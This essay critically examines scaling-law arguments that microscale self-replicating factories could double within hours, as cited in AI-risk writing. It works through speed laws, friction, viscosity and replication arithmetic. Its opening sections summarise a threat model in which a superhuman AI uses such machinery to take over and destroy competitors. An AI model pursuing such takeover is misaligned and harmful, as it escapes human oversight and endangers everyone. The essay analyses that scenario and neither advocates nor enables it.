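# How sound are scaling arguments about the speed of microscale manufacturing in AI risk?

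## The claim to be judged and the three steps inside it

A scaling law is a rule for how a quantity changes when every length in a machine changes by the same factor. A cube shrunk to a tenth of its width has a hundredth of the surface area and a thousandth of the volume. Engineers use such rules to learn about full-sized ships from models in a tank, and biologists use them to compare mice with elephants. Since the 1980s, some writers on nanotechnology have applied them to factories. They reason that small machines finish each motion sooner than large ones, so a factory of very small machines should also make its own weight in products much sooner. If the factory can make working copies of itself from its inputs, it is a self-replicating system, and the number of factories grows by doubling.

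Some writers on AI risk have adopted this reasoning. They worry about an AI far more capable than any person that tries to control the physical world, and they ask how long it would depend on human labour and human-built industry. People would have time to notice and respond if the AI needed decades to build its own machinery, but almost none if it could grow a speck of self-copying machinery into an industry of its own within days.

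### How its users state it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a full version of the argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "the smaller a machine is, the faster it can generally operate." Their example is kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells and takes as many as 200 steps a second. The example supports the claim that smaller machines run faster, but gives less support for any large speedup. Kinesin's stride is about eight billionths of a metre, some ninety million times shorter than a person's, yet it steps only about a hundred times as often as a person walking.

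Yudkowsky and Soares then cite living things as proof that very small factories can exist. Algae are microscopic, run on sunlight and copy themselves, many strains in around ten to twenty hours and one recent strain in just over two. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins to order, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to a universal 3D printer. They treat these abilities as a lower bound on what designed machines could do. Natural selection reaches new designs only through small changes that are each beneficial, and it builds mostly in protein, whose folded shapes depend on forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond. They argue that a designer free of both limits should do better. Citing *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, they say his kind of technology could produce tiny factories that double every hour on conservative assumptions. They also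 cite a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas in which micrometre-sized machines, living on sunlight and air, black out the sky in less than three days. In a footnote, they describe Freitas's number as a middling estimate and say the physical limit might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years.

They conclude that an AI that got this technology a few months before anyone else could plausibly use the lead to destroy every competitor. They concede that showing physics permits such machines does not show that an early superhuman AI could build them. Their best guess is that it could, because the work looks to them mostly like thinking. They also say that their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, does not need the argument, because its takeover story assumes no general ability to build things atom by atom. Refuting the scaling argument would therefore not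 refute the book, but it would remove one reason to expect a very quick takeover.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, approaches small machines through economics. Its rough research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes very fast growth in physical production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without people. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machinery builds almost anything that physics allows. Forethought expects this last stage because "smaller objects are faster to build". It points to bacteria, which copy themselves faster than larger organisms, and to surface area: a small object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in more material per kilogram. This argument is about how quickly material gets in, while Yudkowsky and Soares's is about how quickly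 parts move, and a machine could be fast at one and slow at the other. Forethought links the speed to AI risk by arguing that many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure. Its ceiling on growth, a doubling in days or weeks, is based on animals and not on any law about moving parts.

The argument also appears in online forum discussions, sometimes with explicit numbers. One commenter says that an object a million times smaller covers its own length a million times faster if it moves at the same speed, 10,000 times faster if it has the same power per unit volume, and 1,000 times faster if it has the same acceleration. The commenter concedes that bending and cutting get no faster at the same power per unit volume, and expects only that a robot factory built of small machines would copy itself far faster than the human economy doubles (about 20 years) and more slowly than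 a living cell (about 20 minutes). This is the most careful of the popular versions because it makes clear that the speedup depends on what is held constant as the object shrinks.

### From Feynman to *Nanosystems*

The physicist Richard Feynman set out much of the underlying physics in a December 1959 talk, published in 1960 as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. One of his examples was a flywheel, which tears itself apart if it spins too fast. A smaller wheel comes under the same stress only if it turns proportionally faster, so a wheel a thousand times smaller can safely turn a thousand times faster. He also imagined mechanical hands that make ten sets of hands a quarter of their size, each of which makes ten smaller sets, and so on. He wanted to end up with "a billion tiny factories" drilling and stamping at once. Their billion lathes, each 1/4000 of full size, would together use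 less than two per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe.

Feynman imagined factories that would make parts for computers. People would set them up stage by stage, and he called the programme very long and very difficult. He also warned that things do not all shrink in proportion. Molecular attraction would make small parts cling, so a nut unscrewed from its bolt would not drop off. A tiny petrol engine would not run, because heat would leak away before the fuel could explode.

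Drexler added atomic precision and self-copying. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981) he argued that learning to design proteins would open a path to molecular machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms exactly. His claims about speed came in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The book describes an assembler, a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long that builds things by adding a few atoms at a time. Drexler reasoned that the arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, and so could swing back and forth about fifty million times faster. He assumed that the replicator would contain a billion atoms and place a million atoms a second, so it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. That rate is far below what the arm comparison would allow and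 close to the speed of the fastest enzymes, which he cites in the same passage. His copying time therefore depends less on the scaling law than the arm comparison suggests.

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) set out a technical basis for the programme, including an early chapter on scaling laws. His proposal had by then become a nanofactory, a fixed factory whose molecular-scale machines build large products from simple molecules. Freitas and Merkle report that the design makes about a kilogram of product in about an hour. Drexler gave his briefest statement of the scaling argument in a 2003 exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* with an introduction by Baum (2003), *Nanotechnology*. He wrote that shrinking moving parts by a factor of a million multiplies their frequency of operation by a million, and in a factory "their productivity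 per unit mass" as well. Smalley did not dispute the scaling but objected to the chemistry, doubting that a mechanical arm could make more than a very few reactions go as intended.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Drexler's sentence to Smalley joins a claim about motion to a claim about output. Writers on AI risk add one about power. Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Small machines have short cycle times, the cycle time being the time a machine needs for one working motion, such as placing one part.
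2. Short cycle times mean fast self-copying.
3. Fast self-copying means rapid physical takeover.

The claim about cycle times is ordinary physics, and engineers can check it against existing machines. But fast cycles don't imply fast manufacturing. The quartz crystal in a wristwatch, which is a few millimetres long, vibrates more than thirty thousand times a second without manufacturing anything. To copy itself, a factory has to produce every kind of part it contains, including motors and control circuits, and its slowest essential process limits how fast it can do so. The claim about cycle times could therefore be true even if the claim about copying is false.

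Microscale manufacturing could be fast even if the scaling argument is wrong. Bacteria copy themselves quickly whether or not any law about shrinking lathes is correct. Algae show that a tiny solar-powered factory can double within a day, but not that it does so because small things move faster, let alone that a factory ten times smaller would double ten times faster. The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares uses both the existence proof from biology and a scaling law, and a weakness in one is not necessarily a weakness in the other.

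Fast copying does not by itself lead to takeover. Algae have copied themselves quickly for a very long time, but they run short of light and nutrients, and they cannot build a power station or a weapon. Forethought accepts this general point and requires its replicators to be complex enough to make the machines that make every other machine in a modern economy. Fast copying also does not shorten the time it takes to invent the first replicator, which Yudkowsky and Soares rightly treat as a separate question.

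### Own-mass time and doubling time

Arguments in this field switch between two measures of speed. The own-mass time is the time a machine or factory needs to make products weighing as much as itself. The doubling time is the time a growing population of machines or organisms takes to double in mass or number.

Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy and research group, shows how widely own-mass times can vary in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005). One of his examples is a two-kilogram scanning probe microscope, a laboratory instrument that can move single atoms. If it places ten carbon atoms a second, it needs about 10^25 seconds to deposit its own mass, some twenty million times the age of the universe. (Phoenix prints a number ten times larger, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) He estimates that an inkjet printer prints its own weight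 in ink in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours.

The printer also shows why own-mass time should not be confused with doubling time. It has a very short own-mass time but no doubling time, because it puts out ink rather than more printers. An own-mass time becomes a doubling time only when the output is more of the same productive machinery and the owner puts it to work.

When that condition holds, the doubling time equals the own-mass time, T. Suppose each factory builds a complete copy of itself, which stands idle until it is finished. Then there are two factories after T, four after 2T and eight after 3T. Drexler's replicator works like this. One machine making a copy every thousand seconds would make 36 copies in ten hours. Freitas and Merkle quote him as finding that if every copy also makes copies, there are more than 68 billion (2^36) by then.

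Now suppose instead that each new machine starts work as soon as it leaves the line. The mass M then grows at the rate M/T at every moment, so that after a time t

M(t) = M(0) × e^(t/T)

and the doubling time is T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T. A factory with an own-mass time of a year doubles in a little over eight months. If the owner reinvests only a fraction f of the output and uses the rest for other things, the doubling time rises to 0.69 T/f, so a factory that puts back a tenth of what it makes needs nearly seven years. With everything reinvested, the choice between the two pictures moves the result by less than a third, which is trivial next to the other uncertainties here. The reinvested fraction can matter much more.

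Economists ask the same question in terms of monetary value. Forethought gives the example of a factory worth a billion dollars that produces a billion dollars of new equipment a year, and so could double the stock of capital in a year. At half that output, doubling would take two years. (The formula beside the example is inverted, dividing yearly output by capital, but the worked figures are right.) Value is in one way a better measure than mass, because a kilogram of computer chips is much harder to make than a kilogram of steel beams. A factory that quickly makes its own weight in beams may still be far from able to copy itself.

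### A factory shrunk a million times

The tests of the argument all use the same imaginary factory, which has a mass of 1,000 tonnes to keep the numbers easy. It consists of machines about a metre across and makes its own mass in a year, roughly the doubling time Forethought expects from fully automated factories using present technology.

If every length shrinks by a factor of a million, the metre-sized machines become a micrometre across, about the size of a bacterium. The simplest law, the one in Drexler's sentence to Smalley, keeps the speed of moving parts the same. Each part has a millionth of the distance to travel, so each cycle takes a millionth of the time. The parts the machines handle shrink too, so the factory needs the same number of cycles to make its own mass. The own-mass time therefore falls from a year, about 31.6 million seconds, to about 30 seconds.

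The factory's mass has meanwhile fallen by a factor of a million cubed, to a billionth of a gram. If it only made products, it would make about a milligram of them in a year. The argument therefore depends on the factory using its output to build more factories. Sixty doublings at 30 seconds each would bring the total mass back to 1,000 tonnes in half an hour.

Nobody in this debate predicts doubling as fast as the bare scaling law implies. The hourly doubling that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drexler is more than a hundred times slower, and Forethought's doubling time of days or weeks is thousands of times slower. The uncorrected figure is useful because it is so extreme that the argument must depend mainly on whatever corrections bring the figure down to something believable.

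The fastest bacteria double in about ten minutes under ideal conditions, and the common laboratory species *Escherichia coli* in about twenty, which is 20 to 40 times slower than the shrunken factory. The gap is larger if the law is applied to the molecular machines inside a bacterium instead of the whole cell, which is about a micrometre long. A ribosome is roughly 20 nanometres across, and at that size the law gives an own-mass time of well under a second. By this comparison, bacteria are at least a thousand times slower than the law predicts.

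There are two ways to read this. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably blame biology, since they regard evolution as a poor engineer working in a poor material. But their best examples of bad design are things like the detour a nerve takes down a giraffe's neck, where selection for a better design was weak. Selection for fast growth in a rich medium is strong, at least in bacteria that live by outgrowing their neighbours. The other reading is that the law omits a constraint that neither bacteria nor a factory could avoid. Feynman's talk contains one candidate. He calculated that a car whose parts must be accurate to 4/10,000 of an inch could shrink about 4,000 times before the permitted error came down to ten atoms. If it shrank a million times, the permitted error would be a small fraction of one atom. The shrunken factory therefore cannot be a faithful miniature, and whoever builds it has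 to design it afresh with proportionally looser tolerances.

The candidates appear below in the order they enter the calculation. The speed law comes first, because the choice of what to hold constant can change the answer by as much as a thousandfold, even before practical difficulties. Next is the step from the cycle time of one machine to the copying time of a whole factory. Micromachines that engineers have built then show how closely real devices follow the law, and friction, sticking and wear explain much of what goes wrong with them. Molecular machines need a separate check, since their pace depends on chemistry as much as mechanics. Energy and heat apply to every design, because a factory that makes its own mass in 30 seconds must also take in the energy for that mass and get rid of the waste heat in 30 seconds. The growth rates of living things then provide an independent test of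 the corrected figure. A doubling time is worth converting into a takeover time only if it passes all these checks.

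## Work out which speed law applies

Every speed law for small machines starts from area and volume. Let L be the characteristic length, a single length that stands for a machine's size when its proportions stay the same. Whatever the machine's shape, its surface grows as L² and its volume as L³, so its surface per kilogram goes as 1/L. Engineers call this the square-cube law. The factory shrunk a million times in length therefore has a million times as much surface per kilogram as the full-sized one.

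The young Galileo made a scaling error in public by assuming that stress, or force per unit area, stays the same at every size. *Scaling Laws* (Ghosh, 2011) describes how he lectured on the architecture of Dante's hell while hoping for a chair of mathematics at Pisa. A critic had objected that the roof of rock over this vast cavity was too thin to hold. Galileo answered that the dome of Florence cathedral is about as thin for its width, and it stands. He got the job, but later realised that a dome's weight grows as L³ while the cross-section carrying it grows only as L². The stress therefore grows as L, and a dome enlarged to the size of hell would collapse.

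### Why small parts can move faster

In chapter 2 of *Nanosystems*, Drexler applied this kind of reasoning to machinery. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, lists his starting assumptions: the stress in the parts, their shapes, their speeds and the shapes of their paths all stay the same as the machine shrinks. The laws follow in a few lines, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

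- Force is stress times area, so at constant stress force ∝ L².
- Acceleration is force divided by mass, so acceleration ∝ L²/L³ = 1/L.
- A part that starts from rest covers a distance s in a time √(2s/a), where a is its acceleration. With s ∝ L and a ∝ 1/L, cycle time ∝ L.
- Speed is distance over time, so speed ∝ L/L and does not depend on size.
- Power is force times speed, so power ∝ L² and power per unit volume ∝ 1/L.

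The speed is constant because the stress is constant. A part of density ρ that reaches speed v within its own length L accelerates at about v²/L, which takes a force of about ρL³ × v²/L. Dividing by the area L² gives a stress of about ρv², which doesn't depend on length. A part made of a material of strength σ therefore has a top speed of about √(σ/ρ), whatever its size. For diamond, with the density and working stress that Drexler used, that speed is about 1,700 metres a second.

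Sitaker (2021), in *Scaling laws*, works through an example with a rope that jerks a weight back and forth inside a machine. If the machine becomes three times smaller, the weight becomes 27 times lighter and the rope nine times weaker, so the rope can withstand three times the acceleration. The weight also travels a third of the distance. Over a given distance, acceleration rises with the square of the frequency, so these two threefold changes together let the machine run at most three times as fast before the rope breaks.

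Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the case of a hoop 200 nanometres wide whose rim moves at 1,000 metres a second, which means an acceleration of about a trillion times gravity. By the formula above, a diamond hoop would survive even that, because the stress is only about a third of the working limit.

However, material strength only sets a maximum speed, and ordinary factories run far below it. Robot arms and conveyor belts move at around a metre a second, hundreds of times slower than steel could withstand, because of cost, precision, wear and the limits of their motors. The strength argument shows that a shrunken factory could keep its parts moving at a metre a second without breaking them, but it gives no reason to think the other limits would permit that speed.

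Vibration follows the same rule as motion. A beam's stiffness scales as L and its mass as L³, so its natural frequency, which is proportional to the square root of stiffness over mass, scales as 1/L. Union College's *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems*, a teaching page that tabulates Drexler's laws, lists vibrations as independent of size, but that must be a mistake, since the same table lists time as proportional to L.

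Wear life also shrinks with size. If pressure and speed stay the same, a sliding surface loses the same depth of material every second, and a smaller part has less depth to lose, so its life is proportional to L. Union College calculates that a part with a life of one year would last about 30 milliseconds after a billionfold shrink. In the running case, a million times smaller, it would last about 30 seconds, which is also the factory's own-mass time. Cycle time shrinks by the same factor, so each machine still makes as many parts before it wears out as its full-sized counterpart did. The factory must use the same share of its output for replacements, but make them a million times as often. The wear law is doubtful at this scale, because friction between clean surfaces at the nanoscale does not follow the everyday rule behind it.

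### The exponent depends on what stays constant

Union College illustrates the choice with a one-centimetre cube pushed with a force of one newton. For a cube one nanometre wide, a force of 10^-14 newtons produces the same stress, while 10^-21 newtons produces the same acceleration. These forces differ by a factor of ten million, and which one is appropriate depends on the purpose of the push.

One of three common choices for estimating cycle times is to assume constant speed, as in Drexler's laws. Cycle time is then proportional to length L, which gives the full millionfold speedup.

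If instead the specific power (the power available per kilogram of machine) stays constant, the speedup is smaller. A part that crosses a machine of length L in time t has a speed of about L/t and a kinetic energy per kilogram of about (L/t)². The motor must supply that energy in each cycle, which takes a specific power of about L²/t³. Keeping this constant makes t proportional to L^(2/3). A machine a million times shorter therefore completes each cycle 10,000 times faster, with its parts moving 100 times more slowly.

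Constant acceleration gives a still smaller speedup. If a is constant, the formula √(2s/a) means that cycle time scales as L^(1/2), so the speedup is 1,000. The careful forum commenter gave these same three figures.

Engineers who design micromachines use a more general version by William Trimmer, which Ghosh and Tseng (2016), in *Scaling Law*, both set out. If the driving force scales as L^n, distance as L and mass as L³, then t = √(2sm/F) gives a cycle time that scales as L^((4−n)/2). Constant stress corresponds to n = 2, constant acceleration to n = 3, and surface tension to n = 1. In theory, a machine driven by surface tension therefore runs a billion times faster when it is a million times smaller, which is a thousand times the speedup in the slogan. It could not reach that speed, because the stress in its parts rises as 1/L and would break them.

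When n = 4, there is no speedup. The magnetic force between two wires scales as L⁴ if the current per unit area of wire stays constant, but Tseng also gives it as L³ for constant heat flow and L² for constant temperature rise. The speedup factor for the same pair of wires can therefore be one, a thousand or a million, depending on how hot the designer lets them get.

### What the slogan leaves out

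In all of these cases, the machine's energy goes into accelerating parts. In much of manufacturing, such as cutting, bending and pressing, it goes into deforming the material instead. The energy needed to deform a cubic millimetre of steel does not depend on the size of the tool. If machines of every size have the same power per kilogram and work on pieces in proportion to their own size, their cycle time is the same at every size (L⁰).

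Living things come close to this rule. In *Exploring a Paper on Scaling Laws and the Speed of Animals*, a Physics Forums discussion, a contributor summarises measurements from bacteria of 10^-16 kilograms to whales of 10^5 kilograms. The time taken to travel one body length is roughly the same across the whole range, with a good deal of scatter. Even between the fastest bacterium and the slowest whale, speed in body lengths per second falls only as mass to the power 0.06. If absolute speed were constant, it would fall as mass to the power one third, and an organism a million times shorter would cover a million times as many body lengths per second. By the reasoning about cutting and bending, fixed muscle stress and fixed specific power would produce the observed pattern, though it may have other evolutionary causes.

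Friction changes the exponent too. *What can we learn from scaling*, a set of University of Basel lecture notes, derives the constant-speed law and adds that it holds only without friction. If drag between sliding surfaces is proportional to their area and speed, or L²v, it produces heat at a rate proportional to L²v², which is v²/L per unit volume. If each cubic centimetre of machinery can shed only a fixed amount of heat per second, v must scale as L^(1/2), and cycle time, L/v, also scales as L^(1/2). Constant acceleration gives the same exponent for a different reason.

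With ordinary dry friction, which hardly depends on speed, the heat per unit volume is proportional to v/L. Keeping that heat constant requires speed to fall in proportion to L, so smaller machines don't complete their cycles any faster. Measurements are needed to determine which friction rule real surfaces follow. The limit on heat per unit volume applies to machines packed into a block rather than to a lone micromachine, which has plenty of surface for cooling.

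In a liquid, motion depends on the Reynolds number, ρvL/η, which compares the moving fluid's inertia with its viscosity η. Tseng gives about 10^8 for a swimming blue whale and 10^-6 for a bacterium. At low Reynolds numbers, inertia hardly matters, so a swimmer stops almost at once when it stops pushing. Sweeping a rudder back and forth doesn't move it forward, because the return stroke undoes the forward one. Bacteria swim by turning corkscrew-like tails instead.

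Drag in this regime is proportional to ηLv, so the power needed is proportional to ηLv², or ηv²/L² per unit volume. If the power per unit volume stays constant, speed must fall in proportion to L. A machine a million times smaller then moves a million times more slowly, so each cycle takes as long as before. Constant stress, the assumption behind the million-to-one speedup in a dry machine, gives the same result here because viscous stress is proportional to ηv/L.

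Pumping feedstock through small pipes is subject to the same limit. Ghosh derives that the flow through a pipe scales as L⁴ for a given pressure drop per metre. If the total pressure drop is fixed, the drop per metre scales as 1/L, so the flow scales as L³. The pipe's volume also scales as L³, so a tiny pipe takes as long to empty as a large one.

Even the Reynolds number scales differently depending on what is held constant. Ghosh takes speed as proportional to L and gets L², Tseng takes it as proportional to L^(1/2) and gets L^(3/2), and holding speed constant gives L. All three results are correct given their assumptions about speed.

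Diffusion, the random wandering of molecules, speeds up more with shrinking than mechanical motion does. A molecule's average squared distance from its starting point grows in proportion to time, so crossing a distance L takes about L²/(2D), where D measures how fast the molecule spreads. A small molecule in water has a D of about 10^-9 square metres per second, so it takes around sixteen years to diffuse a metre but half a millisecond to diffuse a micrometre, a trillionfold speedup for a millionfold reduction in distance.

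That figure doesn't apply to factories a metre or more across, because they move materials with pumps and conveyors rather than relying on diffusion. A conveyor moving at a metre a second crosses a micrometre in a millionth of a second, 500 times faster than diffusion, and loses its advantage only at distances of about two nanometres. Diffusion matters for small wet systems because they have trouble moving material any other way. Ghosh notes that fluids in microchannels flow so smoothly that they are very hard to mix.

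The time some steps take does not depend on their size. A chemical reaction happens only when the molecules have enough energy to rearrange their bonds, and how long that takes depends on the temperature and the reaction. Drexler accepts this in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, and insists that the smallest building steps be analyzed using molecular physics rather than as the work of miniature fingers. Simple electrical circuits can also run at a speed that does not depend on size. If all dimensions scale with length L, the resistance of a wire scales as 1/L and the capacitance of a pair of plates as L, so the time to charge the plates through the wire stays the same. Sitaker contrasts this with the shrinking of transistors, which followed different rules and made computer chips faster for decades.

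A process with a scaling exponent of zero can still be fast. An enzyme that completes a million reactions a second is fast, but its speed comes from chemistry and would be the same in a smaller factory, so it does not support the argument that smaller factories work faster.

### The regimes side by side

The table shows the exponent for each limit and how it changes the factory's own-mass time of one year. Each row assumes the same limit applies to every step at every size from a metre down to a micrometre.

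| What limits the machine | Cycle time goes as | Gain for a millionfold shrink | Factory's own-mass time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the parts, or a fixed speed | L | 1,000,000 | 30 seconds |
| Power per kilogram, spent on moving parts | L^(2/3) | 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| Fixed acceleration | L^(1/2) | 1,000 | 9 hours |
| Heat per unit volume, drag proportional to speed | L^(1/2) | 1,000 | 9 hours |
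| Heat per unit volume, dry friction | L⁰ | none | 1 year |
| Power per kilogram, spent on cutting or bending | L⁰ | none | 1 year |
| Power per unit volume in a viscous liquid | L⁰ | none | 1 year |
| Speed of a chemical step | L⁰ | none | 1 year |
| Diffusion | L² | 1,000,000,000,000 | does not apply |

The 60 doublings back to 1,000 tonnes take half an hour at constant speed, a little over two days if specific power is the limit, and about three weeks at constant acceleration. If shrinking the factory doesn't make it double any faster, they take 60 years, which is worse than leaving the factory at its original size.

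Real machines will not stay in one row over a millionfold range of sizes. Take a machine a metre across that moves its parts at a metre a second. Accelerating them takes about one watt per kilogram, which any motor can supply. If the speed of the parts stays constant as the machine shrinks, the power needed per kilogram rises as 1/L and reaches 1,000 watts at a millimetre. If the motors can supply no more than that, the machine works 1,000 times faster at a millimetre than at a metre, but only another 100 times faster at a micrometre. The total speedup is 100,000, and the own-mass time is about five minutes.

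A designer could reduce the power the motor must supply by storing the energy of each stroke in a spring and returning it on the next, so that the motor replaces only the losses. Friction would then determine how much power the motor needs. So the specific power needed to move parts is a reasonable concern, but a less firm limit than the strength of materials or the speed of a reaction.

The same calculation for a machine in water shows the size at which the viscous row applies. At a metre across and a metre a second, the machine's main work is pushing water out of the way, which takes roughly 1,000 watts per cubic metre of machine. If that power density stays fixed, cycle time at first falls as L^(2/3) as the machine shrinks. At about 30 micrometres across, the Reynolds number drops to one and viscosity becomes the main source of drag. By then the machine runs about a thousand times faster,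 and shrinking it further doesn't increase its speed. Its own-mass time levels off at around nine hours. From there, speed rises only as the square root of power, so running ten times faster takes a hundred times the power. A machine the size of a bacterium would need about a billion watts per cubic metre to keep its parts moving through water at a metre a second.

The biologist Steven Vogel describes a general way to find these crossing points. The limits on living things often come from two competing factors, and a ratio of the two with no units, such as the Reynolds number, shows which one dominates. For a factory, one can calculate the shortest cycle time that each limit allows at the given size and take the longest of these.

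### Where the continuum laws stop holding

These derivations all treat matter as a smooth substance whose density, strength and stiffness don't change with size. Drexler knew that this assumption must eventually fail, and his chapter covers corrections to the laws and what lies beyond them. According to Rintamaki, Drexler concluded that the laws are often excellent for mechanical systems whose components are much larger than atoms, reasonably good for heat flow and slowly changing electrical systems, and bad for electrical systems with very short response times.

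Union College's *Scaling of Electromagnetic Systems* shows how the formula for capacitance breaks down at very small scales. A capacitor made of two plates one nanometre square and one nanometre apart has a calculated capacitance of about 10^-20 farads. At five volts it should hold about a third of an electron, but electrons cannot be divided, so the formula no longer applies.

Heat makes small mechanical parts less precise. At room temperature every object jitters, by an amount proportional to the square root of temperature over stiffness. Since stiffness is proportional to length, a part jitters more as it shrinks. After a millionfold shrink, the jitter is a thousand times larger in absolute terms and a billion times larger relative to the part. This is harmless for a robot arm whose jitter starts far smaller than an atom, but matters greatly for an arm that must place single molecules.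 Drexler proposes making the working parts stiff enough (at least 20 newtons per metre) that they wander by about 0.014 nanometres, against a typical tolerance of 0.15 nanometres. He calculates that errors could then be as rare as one in 10^15 operations. Somebody would have to build parts that meet this stiffness requirement, and scaling alone does not ensure that they can.

Other effects do not scale as a power of L. Freitas and Merkle note that in a device controlled by pressure signals sent to tiny pistons, the chance of misreading a signal rises exponentially as the device shrinks. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas adds that a nanoscale component is better thought of as a very large molecule than as a small lump of solid, and that a single stray atom can jam it.

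Rintamaki goes further than Drexler and would abandon continuum models at the nanoscale, even if that takes much more computing. He also complains that Drexler rates his scaling laws as "good" or "moderate to poor" without explaining how he arrived at the ratings. Rintamaki's objection to continuum models is strong for bearings, electrical contacts and the tools that make chemical bonds, but weaker against the speed law for the machines in the running case. A piece of diamond a micrometre thick is several thousand atoms across and has nearly the same density and stiffness as a large piece. Parts a hundredth of that size are only tens of atoms across, and for them the law is a rough guide at best.

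### How misuse shows

The surest sign that a scaling argument is being misused is an exponent or speedup given without stating what stays constant. In *Looking Forward*, a popular account of nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute describes a factory "a million times smaller and working a million times faster". The sentence gives no assumptions about speed, power, friction or heat, so a reader cannot check it. Freitas and Merkle make a similar claim but state their assumption. They say that in a design where small assembly units feed larger ones, a unit half the size runs twice as fast because the product moves through it at the same absolute speed and has half as far to go. An engineer can dispute that by asking whether the speed can stay the same.

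A halfway case is harder to spot. Drexler bases the millionfold gain in output per kilogram, which he also claimed to Smalley, on the idea that the "natural" speeds of mechanical devices do not depend on scale. In the running case, calling these speeds "natural" assumes that parts a micrometre across still move at a metre a second, in a vacuum or a thin gas, with motors or springs handling about a megawatt per kilogram and friction low enough that the machinery does not overheat.

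Drexler himself does not extend the gain to a complete factory. Small parts have to be assembled into large products, and he says the final stage, which joins the largest pieces, limits the output of the whole system. He puts its productivity close to that of final assembly in an ordinary plant.

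## Turn cycle time into the time a factory needs to copy itself

The speed laws give the time for one motion. The time a machine needs to make its own weight in products also depends on how much each motion adds. If a machine of mass M adds a part of mass m in every cycle and completes f cycles a second, its own-mass time is

T = M / (m × f)

The ratio M/m is the number of cycles the machine needs to make its own mass. If the parts shrink along with the machine, both masses fall as L³ and the ratio stays the same. T then falls only because f rises, and under the constant-speed law T falls in proportion to L. Drexler's claim to Smalley, that output per kilogram rises as fast as frequency, depends on the parts shrinking along with the machine.

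The condition cannot hold at every scale, because no part can be smaller than an atom. Suppose each machine in the 1,000-tonne factory has a mass of one tonne and completes one cycle a second. It performs about 32 million cycles in the year it takes to produce its own mass, so the average cycle adds 32 milligrams. (Many motions in a real factory, such as fetching a part or turning it over, add nothing.) If the machine is shrunk a millionfold in length, its mass is a trillionth of a gram and the average cycle adds about 1,600 carbon atoms. To produce its own mass in 30 seconds, it therefore needs a supply of ready-made pieces of about that size and must place one every microsecond. If it added carbon atoms one at a time at the same pace, it would need about 14 hours.

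### A molecular arm and a bench-sized probe

A molecular arm that adds one carbon atom a million times a second makes less than a nanogram of product in a year. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) calculates that it would need more than a billion years to make a gram. But the arm itself weighs almost nothing. Freitas and Merkle estimate that Drexler's smallest complete assembler, which has about 100 moving parts, contains about 20 million atoms. At a million atoms a second, the assembler would make its own mass in product in 20 seconds.

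The two-kilogram scanning probe needs many times the age of the universe to match its own mass, because it has to place 10^26 atoms. If the part stays a single atom while the tool shrinks, M/m falls as L³ and the own-mass time falls as L⁴. Phoenix applies this rule to a probe that shrinks from 10 centimetres to 100 nanometres, which cuts its own-mass time by a factor of 10^24, to ten seconds. (Phoenix prints 100 seconds, which carries over the error in the original figure.) Faster motion accounts for only a factor of a million. The other factor of 10^18 comes from the tool's lower mass, so most of the gain reflects how badly a two-kilogram instrument suits placing atoms.

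In 1996 Freitas proposed a general version of this point, which Freitas and Merkle call the Efficient Replicator Scaling Conjecture. It holds that a replicator works most efficiently with parts about the size of its own. A robot made of centimetre-sized parts would have to assemble millimetre-sized ones into larger pieces before it could use them, and it would have to cut down anything much bigger. Nobody has proved the conjecture. If it is right, small machines are best for building from molecules, but they have no general advantage over large machines supplied with parts of a convenient size.

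The estimated copying time also depends on what counts as one operation. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall considers a simple arm and controller that together contain ten million atoms. Hall allows 10,000 small motor steps for each atom the arm places, including tool changes. At a million steps a second, the arm places 100 atoms a second, and the machine needs about 28 hours to copy itself. If each step placed an atom, the same machine would need ten seconds.

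Adding arms does not shorten this time, because a replicator with two arms builds twice as fast but has about twice as much to build. Hall concludes that adding more of the same parts is useless inside a replicator, while specialisation can help a great deal. A unit that does only one job can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm, so if the factory keeps it busy, it increases output proportionally more than mass.

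### Convergent assembly

Drexler's nanofactory uses specialised machines of many sizes. Small machines build small parts, and larger, slower machines join them in stages, a process called convergent assembly. In an example from Drexler that Freitas and Merkle quote, ordinary robots assemble a car from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have made from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down. Each level makes the pieces about ten times shorter, so ten levels are enough to get from a car to molecules.

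In the 1992 design, small organic molecules arrive dissolved in a liquid, and sorting devices pick out the right ones and turn them to face the same way. Mills carry them past each other on moving belts, where each station performs a single reaction. The mills build blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and a micrometre across. Manipulator arms take over at a micrometre and join the blocks into larger ones, which they pass to larger, slower arms. After ten stages, the system produces an object of about a kilogram, about 20 centimetres in size, roughly every hour. The system itself has a mass of about a kilogram too, so its own-mass time is about an hour. That is also its copying time if it can make all its own components.

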